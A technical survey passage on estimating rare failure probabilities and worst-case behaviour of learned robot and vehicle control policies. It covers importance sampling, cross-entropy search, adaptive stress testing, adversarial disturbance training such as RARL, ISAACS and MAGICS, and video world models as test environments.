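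Sampling in proportion to $f$ instead of its square root would send 99% of the tests to the hard starts, but the variance would be exactly the same as with random testing. Most estimates would be accurate, but one time in 10,000 a failure would turn up among the other starts with a weight of 101, making the estimate about a hundred times too high.

Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 guided runs or 510,000 random ones to estimate the humanoid's failure probability within a factor of three with 95% confidence. For driving, they needed 750 guided runs or 11,000 random ones. These reductions, 34-fold and about 15-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure. Testers looking for one failure can concentrate on the most dangerous starts, but to estimate the probability they have to account for every kind of failure.

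They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random tests. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Establishing the reference values took 8 million runs, or 231 days of processor time.

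### When the predictor misses a way of failing

In theory, a wrong predictor makes the estimate less efficient but does not bias it, as long as the predictor never outputs zero where failures can occur. If it underestimates the risk of some starts, the program tests them less often but gives each of their failures a larger weight, so the average over many repetitions of the whole test campaign stays correct. The estimate from a single campaign may still be badly wrong.

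Suppose that, in the example above, one in a thousand starts has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, but the predictor rates these starts as safe as the ordinary ones. The true failure probability is then about 0.0002, twice as high as before. Only one guided test in 2,000 uses such a start, so a campaign of 10,000 tests has about a 60% chance of producing none of these failures. In that case, the estimate is near 0.0001, half the true value. The error estimated from the spread of the results is only 20%, because the spread reflects only the failures that occurred. In the other 40% of campaigns, at least one such failure appears with a weight of 1.99, and the estimate is 0.0003 or more.

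Several methods limit the weights by drawing a fixed share $\lambda$ of the tests from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this for tests of language models. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does it for the starting states of a control system and uses the limit to derive an upper confidence bound on the failure probability.

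Such a limit prevents a single failure from dominating the estimate, but it does not help find failures that the tests miss. In the example, the weights never exceed 2, yet the estimate is still usually too low. If 10,000 guided tests produce no failure outside the known hard starts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the contribution of such failures is still about 0.0006, six times the estimate.

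Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it already contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. They also argue that their predictor must have covered the important failures, because badly neglecting any of them would have made the estimates vary wildly. The reference values from their very long random tests support this, but tests that long would be impractical on a physical robot.

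### Do weak and strong policies fail alike?

The training method assumes that the finished policy fails mostly in the same situations as earlier versions of it. The humanoid results partly support this assumption. One of the five policies no longer failed from any of the starting poses that had caused failures during its training, but the predictor still found failures within 56 runs for every policy. It had evidently learned which kinds of pose are difficult, not just the particular poses in the log.

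Retraining a policy can also introduce new failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) retrained policies on situations that a learned predictor rated as risky. In about 120,000 matched test runs on a simulated four-legged robot, the retrained policy succeeded in 681 runs that the old one had failed, and failed in 335 where the old one had succeeded. On a set of two-armed manipulation tasks, retraining repaired 19 failures and introduced eight. Chance may account for some of these changes, but a predictor trained only on the old policy could easily rate the new failures as safe.

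A log of weaker versions may also be missing, for instance when an engineer starts from a downloaded model. An alternative, used by He and colleagues, is to label runs of the policy they want to improve. This took 40,000 runs for one set of simulated tabletop tasks. The policy failed in about 2% of its test runs, so 40,000 runs would include hundreds of failures. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs, the same number of runs would probably include no falls.

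### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, an older approach, learns where to test without a log from weaker policies. It starts with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, over starting conditions or disturbances. It samples a batch, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, refits the distribution to the conditions in those runs and samples again. After several rounds, many of the runs fail, and importance weights convert their frequency into a failure probability.

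The method needs a graded score to identify which runs came close to failure. Uesato and colleagues did not test it, arguing that a signal of only "fell" or "did not fall" would give it too little information. But the humanoid's lowest head height is a graded score, so their experiments don't show how well the method would have done.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares the cross-entropy method with its own method on four simulated systems. Both methods sample disturbances at every time step, such as a torque on a pendulum or an error in an aircraft's measured roll angle. The version of the cross-entropy method tested uses the same distribution of disturbances in every state. The paper's own method instead uses a trained network that takes the current state and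 outputs the mean and spread of the next disturbance.

Training starts with a set of simulated runs. In each round, the network generates new runs, and each may replace an old run with a probability that depends on how likely the new run is under ordinary conditions and how close it comes to failure. The network then learns to reproduce the disturbances in the updated set. A smooth curve replaces the sharp boundary between failure and success, so near misses also guide the training.

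The table gives the average absolute error, as a share of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Failure probability | Random | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

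The pendulum can fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were about half the true value and hardly differed between trials. Consistent results across trials are therefore no evidence that an evaluation has found every kind of failure. The state-dependent network found both kinds of failure because it pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning.

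The reference value for the pendulum came from 10 million random runs. Only about 200 of them failed, so the reference value has an error of about 7%. The experiment cannot show whether the new method's error is smaller than this.

### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly et al., 2020) splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which can be estimated with a few hundred samples.

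The method moves a set of samples through a series of distributions, from ordinary conditions towards failures. Let $m(x)$ be the safety margin minus the failure threshold, so that it is positive for safe runs. Up to a constant, the density at stage $k$ is

$$\rho_k(x)=d_0(x)\,e^{-\beta_k\max(m(x),\,0)}.$$

At the first stage $\beta_0=0$, so the samples follow the ordinary distribution. As $\beta_k$ grows, failures come to dominate the sample. At each stage, the program copies promising samples and then moves each one at random, using the slope of the margin to steer it towards failure. It also estimates the ratio between the total masses of neighbouring densities. Multiplying these ratios together, and then by the share of failures in the final sample, gives the failure probability. Normalizing flows, networks that reversibly transform one distribution into another, bring neighbouring stages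 closer together and make the ratios more accurate.

Unlike the cross-entropy method, this one doesn't require the failures to fit a simple family of distributions. Sinha and colleagues used it to study rocket designs and compare two learned navigation systems. However, it needs the slope of the safety margin with respect to the test conditions, either from the simulator or from a second model that approximates it. For a walking robot, this slope may be unreliable because a small change in timing can determine whether a foot catches an obstacle.

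### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of estimating the total probability of all failures. It treats the choice of disturbances as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent chooses the disturbance $x_t$ at each step and the policy under test responds. For a complete run, the agent's reward is

$$\sum_t\log p(x_t\mid s_t)-\begin{cases}0&\text{if the policy failed}\\ d&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

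where $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance under ordinary conditions. The sum is the logarithm of the density of the whole sequence, so unlikely disturbances cost the agent more. The miss distance $d$, which *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) lists as part of the standard reward, guides the search before it has found any failure. Adversaries that look for the worst outcome omit the likelihood term and rely on a fixed limit on the disturbances.

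*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The results formed part of the case for certifying the system. That study searched for failures with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible disturbances. In tests of automated vehicles, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than Monte Carlo tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

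The most likely failure gives engineers something specific to fix, but it may account for little of the total risk. If one sequence of events ending in a crash has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand others have a probability of one in ten million each, the most likely sequence accounts for about 1% of crashes. Delecki and colleagues also note that methods of this kind tend to converge on a single failure.

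### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

Crashes in ordinary traffic are so rare that almost all driving data contain no information about them. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names this problem. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses it by training the surrounding traffic to create dangerous situations for the car under test.

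The other vehicles drive normally most of the time, following patterns from recorded traffic. At selected moments, a network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Each step of normal driving multiplies the run's importance weight by one, so the weights grow far less than if the network changed the traffic's behaviour at every step.

Training uses only critical moments, when a rough calculation indicates that a crash could occur within about a second. The program removes all other steps and joins the remaining ones. In one experiment, where the aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this editing removed 99.3% of the steps. The reinforcement learning algorithm made no progress without the editing but succeeded with it.

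To estimate a crash rate, the network has to reduce the estimate's variance, not just cause crashes. Feng and colleagues give it zero reward for a run without a crash and a penalty based on the importance weights for a run that ends in one. The average penalty equals the mean square of the weighted outcomes, so a higher reward means a more precise estimate. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, it produced more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. Collecting the training data with a fixed traffic policy fixed this.

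On a simulated two-lane road, random testing needed 190 million runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate within 30%. Testing with the trained traffic needed an average of 91,000. The estimated crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed with those from 234 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic, which makes this one of the best-checked results for learned rare-event testing. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining.

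Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, with the other vehicles existing only in a simulator connected to the car's software. The estimates needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach a precision that would take random testing more than 20 million. Nobody could run that many track tests, so the speed-up was calculated, and no independent crash rate exists to show whether the trained traffic missed a type of crash.

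### Predictors that also choose the training data

Recent work uses the same predictors to improve policies as well as test them. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a successor to dense reinforcement learning that trains the driving system on near misses as well as crashes. Near misses were about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, so they provide a stronger training signal, much as weaker policies did for the humanoid. The report cites a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance.

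He and colleagues extend this approach to legged robots and robot arms. Their predictor, a "criticality world model", outputs only a risk score. For the four-legged robot, the score depends on the robot's state, the nearby ground and a bump or hollow that the test program might place in its path. At each step, the program chooses among 10,000 shapes, favouring those with high scores. Because the program records the probability of each choice, the importance weights are correct even though the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

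The original policy failed in 0.036% of runs under ordinary conditions, so 120,000 random runs would have produced about 43 failures. The guided tests produced at least 681. After six rounds of retraining and a change to the rule for switching between the old and new policies, the estimated failure rate was 0.015%.

Another test used a real arm that places a banana on a plate, with a predictor trained on 99 labelled runs. With 50 guided trials per policy, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%) to 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%). Fifty random trials at the original failure rate would give an interval about 17 percentage points wide instead of 10.5, so the guidance appears to have helped. But the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12, and the intervals do not account for failures that the tests missed because of the predictor.

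In this system, one predictor selects the training data, decides when the retrained policy takes over from the original one, and chooses the tests. If it rates a dangerous situation as safe, the training data will include few examples of that situation, the original policy will stay in control, and the tests will rarely cover it. Random trials, or tests chosen by a separately trained predictor, would be more likely to expose such a fault.

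## Adversary networks that push a policy to its worst case

An adversary network acts throughout a run, whereas a failure predictor selects only the starting state and leaves the rest to chance. At each step, the adversary receives the current state and outputs a disturbance, such as a push, a sensor error or a move by another car, chosen to make the policy under test do as badly as possible. Testers use adversaries to estimate the worst outcome, which random disturbances seldom reveal.

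### The evaluation game

The tester freezes the policy $\pi$ and limits the disturbances, for example to 40 newtons at each step. The adversary $\mu$ is a second network that outputs a disturbance $d_t$ from the permitted set $D$. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. If the tester is measuring return, the adversary's reward at each step is $-r_t$. If the tester is measuring safety, the adversary minimises the safety margin, which is the smallest signed distance $\ell(s_t)$ to the failure set along the run.

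Only the adversary learns in this game. The frozen policy acts as a fixed part of the physics:

$$s_{t+1}=f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t),d_t\big).$$

This is an ordinary system with state $s$ and action $d$, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the adversary. The adversary's task may be easier than the policy's, because a horizontal push on the humanoid has only two components, whereas the policy had to learn 21 joint commands.

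The adversary's critic estimates the policy's worst-case value. For the safety margin, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, prove that the worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies

$$V^\pi(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \min_{d\in D}V^\pi(s')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ depends on the disturbance. This is the fixed-policy safety equation from the section on safety critics, with an added minimum over disturbances. It needs the same discounting before repeated updates reliably converge.

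### What a failure proves

Let $V^{\pi,\mu}$ be the margin that the policy keeps against one trained adversary. That adversary is only one of many that the limit permits, so the true worst case $V^\pi$ is at least as bad. A bound from the other side requires a calculation that allows the disturbance more than its real limit. Together they give

$$V_{\text{low}}\le V^\pi\le V^{\pi,\mu}.$$

The braking car shows how to use the two bounds. It is 10 metres from a wall, travels at 8 m/s and normally brakes at 4 m/s². Suppose a slippery road can reduce its braking by up to 1 m/s². A poorly trained adversary finds a reduction of only 0.5 m/s², while a conservative calculation assumes 1.5 m/s².

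| | Loss of braking | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adversary | 0.5 m/s² | 9.1 m | +0.9 m |
| True worst case | 1 m/s² | 10.7 m | −0.7 m |
| Cautious calculation | 1.5 m/s² | 12.8 m | −2.8 m |

The tester sees only the first and last rows, and cannot tell from them whether the car can hit the wall. A tester who relied on the adversary alone would wrongly call the car safe. If further training brought the adversary to a reduction of 0.9 m/s², the margin would be −0.3 metres. This would prove that the car can hit the wall, because anyone could replay the run in the simulator. At 7 m/s, the cautious calculation gives a stopping distance of 9.8 metres and a margin of at least +0.2 metres, which proves that the car stops in time whatever the adversary does.

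A failure found by an adversary network shows that the policy can fail in the simulator used, under disturbances within the set limit. Finding no failure doesn't prove that the policy is safe, because the adversary may have been too weak to find one.

The upper bound has to come from running the adversary, not from its critic's output. Training tends to push the adversary towards disturbances whose damage the critic overestimates, just as it pushes a policy towards actions that the policy's own critic overrates. If the critic predicts a margin of −0.1 metres but the replayed run has a margin of +0.2 metres, the adversary has not found a failure. When the dynamics are random, the tester also has to average over many runs, which adds sampling error.

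### Adversaries that falsify sensor readings

An adversary can also disturb the policy's inputs, shifting each observation by at most $\epsilon$ while the robot's true state stays the same. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier methods that learn these shifts by reinforcement learning. ATLA alternates between training the policy and training an attacker, and PA-AD is a more efficient attacker that can replace the one in ATLA. Both require extra simulated runs, and learning the attack can be harder than learning the original task, especially when the observations are images.

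A policy whose commands barely change under a small sensor error can still be fragile. In an example from the paper, two policies both reach home, but one passes so close to a bomb that even a tiny deviation can be disastrous.

Liang and colleagues estimate the worst case without training an attacker. A false reading can harm the robot only by changing the policy's command, so they first work out which commands the policy could give for any reading within $\epsilon$ of the truth. If $A(s)$ is that set, the worst-case critic satisfies

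$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'\in A(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For the humanoid, this means searching over 21 commands instead of 67 false readings. To find the set of commands an attack could cause, a program passes the range of possible readings through the network layer by layer and records an upper and lower limit for each output. The limits are deliberately loose, so if the knee command could really vary between 0.20 and 0.35, the program might return 0.15 to 0.40. The critic therefore allows for some commands that no attack could cause, which makes the exact solution of its equation a lower bound on the worst-case return. The policy's return under an actual attack gives an upper bound.

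A trained critic only approximates that solution. For continuous commands, Liang and colleagues search for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent. If the search misses the worst command, the training target is too high and the critic's lower bound may exceed the true value, so the critic gives useful evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

Liang and colleagues also used the critic to train policies. On the two-legged Walker, their policy earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than one trained with PA-AD, and used about half as many training samples. Their policy lowered its body, while the one trained with PA-AD had learned to hop on one leg, which they interpret as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

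### Falsification against a formal specification

Some safety rules are hard to express as a reward for an adversary. One German traffic rule forbids overtaking on the right except in congested traffic, so whether a car breaks it depends on a sequence of events. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) expresses such rules in metric temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and searches for a run that breaks them.

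The search needs a graded score, called the robustness value. Each basic statement gets a signed distance, positive if the statement is true. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value over time. Suppose a car must never hit the vehicle ahead and never reverse. If its smallest gap during a run is 1.5 metres and its lowest speed is 3 m/s, the robustness value is 1.5. A negative value means the run broke the rule. The score may mix metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects which near miss the search moves toward.

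The method uses the cross-entropy search described in the section on failure predictors, rather than an adversary network, to choose the initial conditions and accelerations of the vehicle ahead. The search produces a fixed sequence of disturbances that does not react to the car. Such a sequence can be as damaging as a reactive adversary when the simulator and policy are deterministic, because every reaction is predictable. If the dynamics are random, however, it can miss failures that depend on disturbing the car at the right moment.

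The researchers tested the method on an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control. They first trained each policy without interference, because early disturbances slowed learning, and then continued training it on the failures the search found. The resulting policies broke the safety rule less often in test traffic than policies trained either without an adversary or against an adversary network.

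### Training the policy together with its adversary

Most adversary networks come from work that aims to make policies more robust. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argue that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected adds a force against the motion at each contact. A policy that withstands all forces up to some limit should therefore cope with many differences between the simulator and the real world.

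Their algorithm, RARL, improves the policy for several iterations while the adversary stays fixed, then freezes the policy and improves the adversary, and repeats both phases. The second phase is the same as the evaluation game, but it usually stops long before the adversary has found the most damaging strategy.

The adversary can apply forces that the policy cannot. It pushes the foot in two dimensions on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. Adversarial training gave a higher average reward than ordinary training on four of the five tasks, even with no adversary at test time. The two methods did about equally well on the fifth, a simple pendulum.

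### Why joint training can cycle or stall

Suppose a robot leans left by an amount $\theta$ and the adversary pushes from the left with strength $\psi$, where negative values mean the right. Leaning into the push helps, so the margin changes by $\theta\psi$. The solution is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the robot stands upright and the adversary doesn't push. But if the robot starts by leaning left, the adversary learns to push from the right. The policy then learns to lean right, the adversary switches to the left, and the cycle repeats. If both follow their gradients simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.1, one cycle takes about 63 updates and leaves them 37% further from the solution.

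An adversary saved at the end of such training may have learned to attack only recent versions of the policy. For example, it may push from the right when the final policy is vulnerable to pushes from the left. Freezing the finished policy and training a new adversary against it is safer for evaluation because it removes the cycling, but the new adversary can still converge to a mediocre attack.

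Joint training can also stall when one side is too strong. Pinto and colleagues note that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the policy from doing its task. The policy then fails whatever it tries and has little to learn from. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reduces this problem by rewarding the adversary for the ratio of the policy's accumulated cost to the accumulated squared force. If doubling the force triples the cost, the ratio falls by a quarter, so the adversary gets less reward for the larger push.

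Lee and Lee tested the method on a cart balancing two linked poles. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, the poles fell in 8% of runs with their policies, compared with 54% to 100% for policies trained with the five main rival methods, including RARL. On the easier task with one pole, RARL did better than their method under the largest force. They point out that a constant force is not a worst-case test, since a smaller force with better timing might do more damage.

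Leader-follower training takes account of the adversary's reply. Suppose the margin in the leaning example is instead

$$J(\theta,\psi)=\theta\psi+\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac14\psi^2.$$

For any lean $\theta$, the most damaging push is $\psi=-2\theta$, which gives $J=-\tfrac12\theta^2$, so the policy should stand upright. If the policy instead treats the push as fixed, the term $\tfrac12\theta^2$ rewards leaning further. When the policy and adversary learn at the same rate, they spiral away from the solution. When the adversary learns more than twice as fast and the updates are small, they spiral towards it, because the adversary is always close to its best reply before the policy moves.

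Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, combine leader-follower updates with an adversary that gradually makes the task harder. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) gives both the policy and the adversary a bonus for random behaviour, which makes the solution easier to find. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, instead train the policy against a group of adversaries, so that it cannot succeed by countering just one.

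### ISAACS and MAGICS

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, train three networks together: a controller that tries to keep the robot safe, a disturbance that tries to make it fail, and a safety critic that both share. The critic learns from the equation

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\min_{d\in D}V(s')\Big\}.$$

The minimum over $d$ comes after the maximum over $a$, so the disturbance can respond to the controller's current command. Giving the disturbance this advantage is the cautious choice for a safety analysis. During training, Hsu and colleagues also play saved controllers and disturbances against one another and rank them on a leaderboard.

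The critic's output applies to the controller trained with it, so to evaluate a different policy, a tester has to freeze that policy and drop the maximum over commands. The estimate also depends on the strength of the disturbance. Li and colleagues, who train a similar trio, report no safety violations under learned worst-case disturbances on classic control tasks, but this shows only that their adversaries found no failures.

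In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) add leader-follower updates to this design. The disturbance learns faster than the controller, and the critic's update takes into account how both will respond to it. They prove that training converges to a solution if it starts close enough to one and the learning rates meet certain conditions. The theorem gives no bound on how close it must start, and the solution may not be the best one overall. Each critic update requires 1.8 to 5.5 times as much computation, depending on the underlying algorithm.

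Their main experiment is a round-robin tournament on a pendulum. The controller wins if it swings the pendulum up in time and then holds it within 10 degrees of vertical while the disturbance applies an opposing torque. The table shows the share of games each controller won. "Faster disturbance" omits the change to the critic, and "equal rates" also makes the learning rates equal. A2C is an actor-critic algorithm that learns only from fresh rollouts, whereas SAC also reuses old ones.

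| Controller | Against MAGICS disturbance | Against faster disturbance | Against equal-rates disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS, A2C | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Faster disturbance, A2C | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Equal rates, A2C | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| MAGICS, SAC | 66.5% | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Faster disturbance, SAC | 51.5% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Equal rates, SAC | 61.3% | 60.3% | 80.3% |

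The SAC results show that a weak adversary can badly mislead a tester. All three controllers win 80% to 83% of their games against the equal-rates disturbance, and the one trained with the faster disturbance wins most often. That same controller has the lowest win rate of the three, 51.5%, when it faces the MAGICS disturbance.

No single disturbance is the strongest against every controller. The MAGICS controller trained with A2C had its best result against the disturbance it trained with and its worst against one from another method. The best available estimate of a controller's worst case is therefore the lowest number in its row. By that measure, the MAGICS controller trained with SAC leads the equal-rates one by only three points, which may be due to chance. Even these lowest numbers are probably too high, because none of the disturbances trained against a frozen controller.

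MAGICS had a clearer advantage on HalfCheetah, where the score is the total reward. With A2C, its controller earned between 968 and 1,122 depending on the disturbance, while the other two earned between 285 and 409. With SAC, its controller earned between 1,444 and 1,557, and the other two earned between 990 and 1,229.

A tester can train several adversaries from different random seeds against one frozen policy and report the most damaging. If each has a 40% chance of finding an existing failure, and the chances are independent, all five of five adversaries will miss it about 8% of the time. In practice they share an algorithm and a network design, so they may all miss the same failure. The tester should also rerun the most damaging adversary on fresh rollouts, because the lowest of several noisy averages is likely to be too low.

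Wang and colleagues also tested MAGICS on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motors and a state described by 36 numbers. In the training simulator, the disturbance could pull the robot with up to 50 newtons of force. A person then pulled the real robot from different angles. The MAGICS controller kept it from falling for the full 25 seconds, although the pull peaked above 120 newtons, more than twice the training limit. The ISAACS controller, trained with the same limit, failed under a pull that peaked below 120 newtons. This is encouraging evidence that robustness learned in simulation carries over to a real robot. But the person did not repeat the same pulls for both controllers or search for the most damaging ones, so the test does not establish either controller's worst case.

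### Choosing the disturbance limit

If the disturbance limit is too tight, the adversary cannot reproduce disturbances that the robot will meet in use. If it is too loose, every policy fails, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

Testing several force limits and reporting the margin at each is more informative than testing one, and it also provides a check on the adversaries. Any push allowed under a 30-newton limit is also allowed under a 40-newton limit, so the true worst-case margin cannot improve as the limit rises. If the trained adversaries reduce the margin to +0.42 metres at 30 newtons but only to +0.47 metres at 40, the second adversary has not found the worst case, and the tester can replace its result with +0.42.

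A limit of 40 newtons on the force at each step permits a steady push for the whole run as well as a brief shove. If nothing resists it, a steady push can change the speed of a 40-kilogram robot by up to 1 m/s every second. A tester simulating gusts of wind may also need to limit the total push or how quickly the force can change.

Some failures are unrealistic even within the limit. The adversary may exploit a flaw in the simulator's contact physics, or create a situation that no policy could survive. Wang, Nair and Althoff avoid impossible driving scenarios by starting the vehicle ahead at no less than a safe distance,

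$$\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,\delta,$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars, $a_{\max}$ is their maximum braking and $\delta$ is the reaction delay. With their values of 10 m/s² and 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s needs a gap of 34 metres. From there, full braking avoids a crash, so any collision is the policy's fault.

### Adversaries inside learned world models

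Many robot tasks have no simulator in which an adversary could apply forces. A robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate may fail because the spatula has too little oil, a quantity that nobody has modelled. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) places the adversary inside a world model trained on recordings of the task. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next latent state, and the adversary shifts that distribution towards bad outcomes. A safety critic and a controller learn from the resulting simulated runs.

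A latent state has no physical units, so the tester cannot set the adversary's limit in newtons. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, instead limits how much the shifted prediction can differ from the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a Gaussian prediction, moving the mean by $k$ standard deviations gives a divergence of $k^2/2$. They set the limit using held-out recordings, so that it covers the differences between the model's predictions and what happened. A second network penalises the adversary for reaching latent states unlike those in the training data.

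They tested these limits on a simulated car whose position an unseen disturbance could shift. The system was simple enough for a grid solver to compute the correct answer.

| Adversary | Safe states rated unsafe | Unsafe states rated safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 33.7% |
| Calibrated limit | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Half the limit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the limit | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| No penalty for unfamiliar states | 75.9% | 0% |

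The table shows both mistakes discussed above. The adversary misses real dangers when its limit is too tight and produces failures that cannot happen when the limit is too loose. The penalty for unfamiliar states matters as much as the size of the limit.

In a simulated task where an arm slid one block onto another, a safety filter trained with LUCID cut one policy's failure rate from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. Without the penalty, the filter intervened so much that the robot never completed the task, and 43% of runs still failed. On the real egg task, LUCID's filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

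These results measure how well the filter protects the robot, so they are only indirect evidence that the adversary finds the true worst case. The adversary cannot produce an outcome that the world model has never learned, and it may still exploit the model's errors because the limits are penalties that it can partly violate. A failure found in a world model may therefore not be real, and the tester has to reproduce it on the robot or in a trusted simulator.

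LUCID does not work with diffusion models that generate video, because they don't output an explicit distribution for the next state. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) attacks such models without training an adversary network. In its setup, the diffusion model's starting noise completely determines the video for a given scene and set of robot actions. *StressDream* adjusts that noise by gradient ascent until a vision-language model rates a described failure, such as "the coffee beans spill", as likely in the video.

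Unrestricted changes to the noise produce implausible videos. For a robot-arm model with 57,600 noise values, a typical noise vector has a length very close to $\sqrt{57{,}600}=240$, so the method penalises other lengths, along with patterns that random noise would not contain. On 100 recorded action sequences that had led to failures, the method produced a failure in 94% of cases, compared with 54% for choosing the worst of several random videos with the same computing budget. This test did not measure false alarms because it included no successful sequences. In a separate driving test, the method could not generate collisions from a model whose training data contained none.

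## Learned world models as test environments

A video model can serve as an ordinary test environment as well as a place to search for worst cases. The engineer gives the model a photograph of a real scene, and the model generates what the cameras would show next as the policy acts. The engineer can then estimate the policy's success rate from the share of generated runs that succeed, without moving the robot. Most of this work concerns robot arms that handle everyday objects.

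### Running a policy inside a video model

At each turn of the loop, the policy receives the current camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and outputs a short series of commands, often about a second's worth. The video model takes those commands and the images so far, and generates the images for the same stretch of time. The policy then receives the newest generated images and chooses its next commands. If $\hat O_k$ stands for the images at turn $k$, $A_k$ for the commands and $g$ for the instruction, the loop is

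$$A_k\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat O_k,g),\qquad \hat O_{k+1}\sim M(\cdot\mid\hat O_0,\dots,\hat O_k,A_k).$$

Only the first images, $\hat O_0$, are real. After 8 to 30 simulated seconds, a person or a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text as input and outputs text) scores the video. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

Many policies also need the robot's joint angles, which a video doesn't contain. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the joint speeds the policy commands. This assumes the arm moves exactly as commanded, so if an obstacle blocked it, the policy would still receive joint angles for an arm that had kept moving.

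Learned models of joint angles and speeds cannot test a policy that acts from images, because they don't produce images. A physics simulator can produce them, but someone has to build a 3D model of every object and match the colours and lighting of the real scene. Cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate. A video model needs only a photograph to start from, because it has already learned from recordings how objects, cloth and liquids usually look and move.

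Generating a single run with a learned world model takes a modest amount of computing. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of the robot policy OpenVLA that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real runs, or 2.4 minutes per run. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each with 100 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors, or 1.4 minutes per run, and nobody had to reset a table or guard a robot. Building the model takes far more resources. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on about 13,000 hours of video. An engineer also needs some real trials to find out how far to trust the result.

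### The Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) compares a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The researchers further trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video generator, on robot recordings so that it predicts images from a planned sequence of arm positions. Their robot has two arms and four cameras. The model generates the four views together as one tiled picture, so that an object hidden from one camera can still appear in another.

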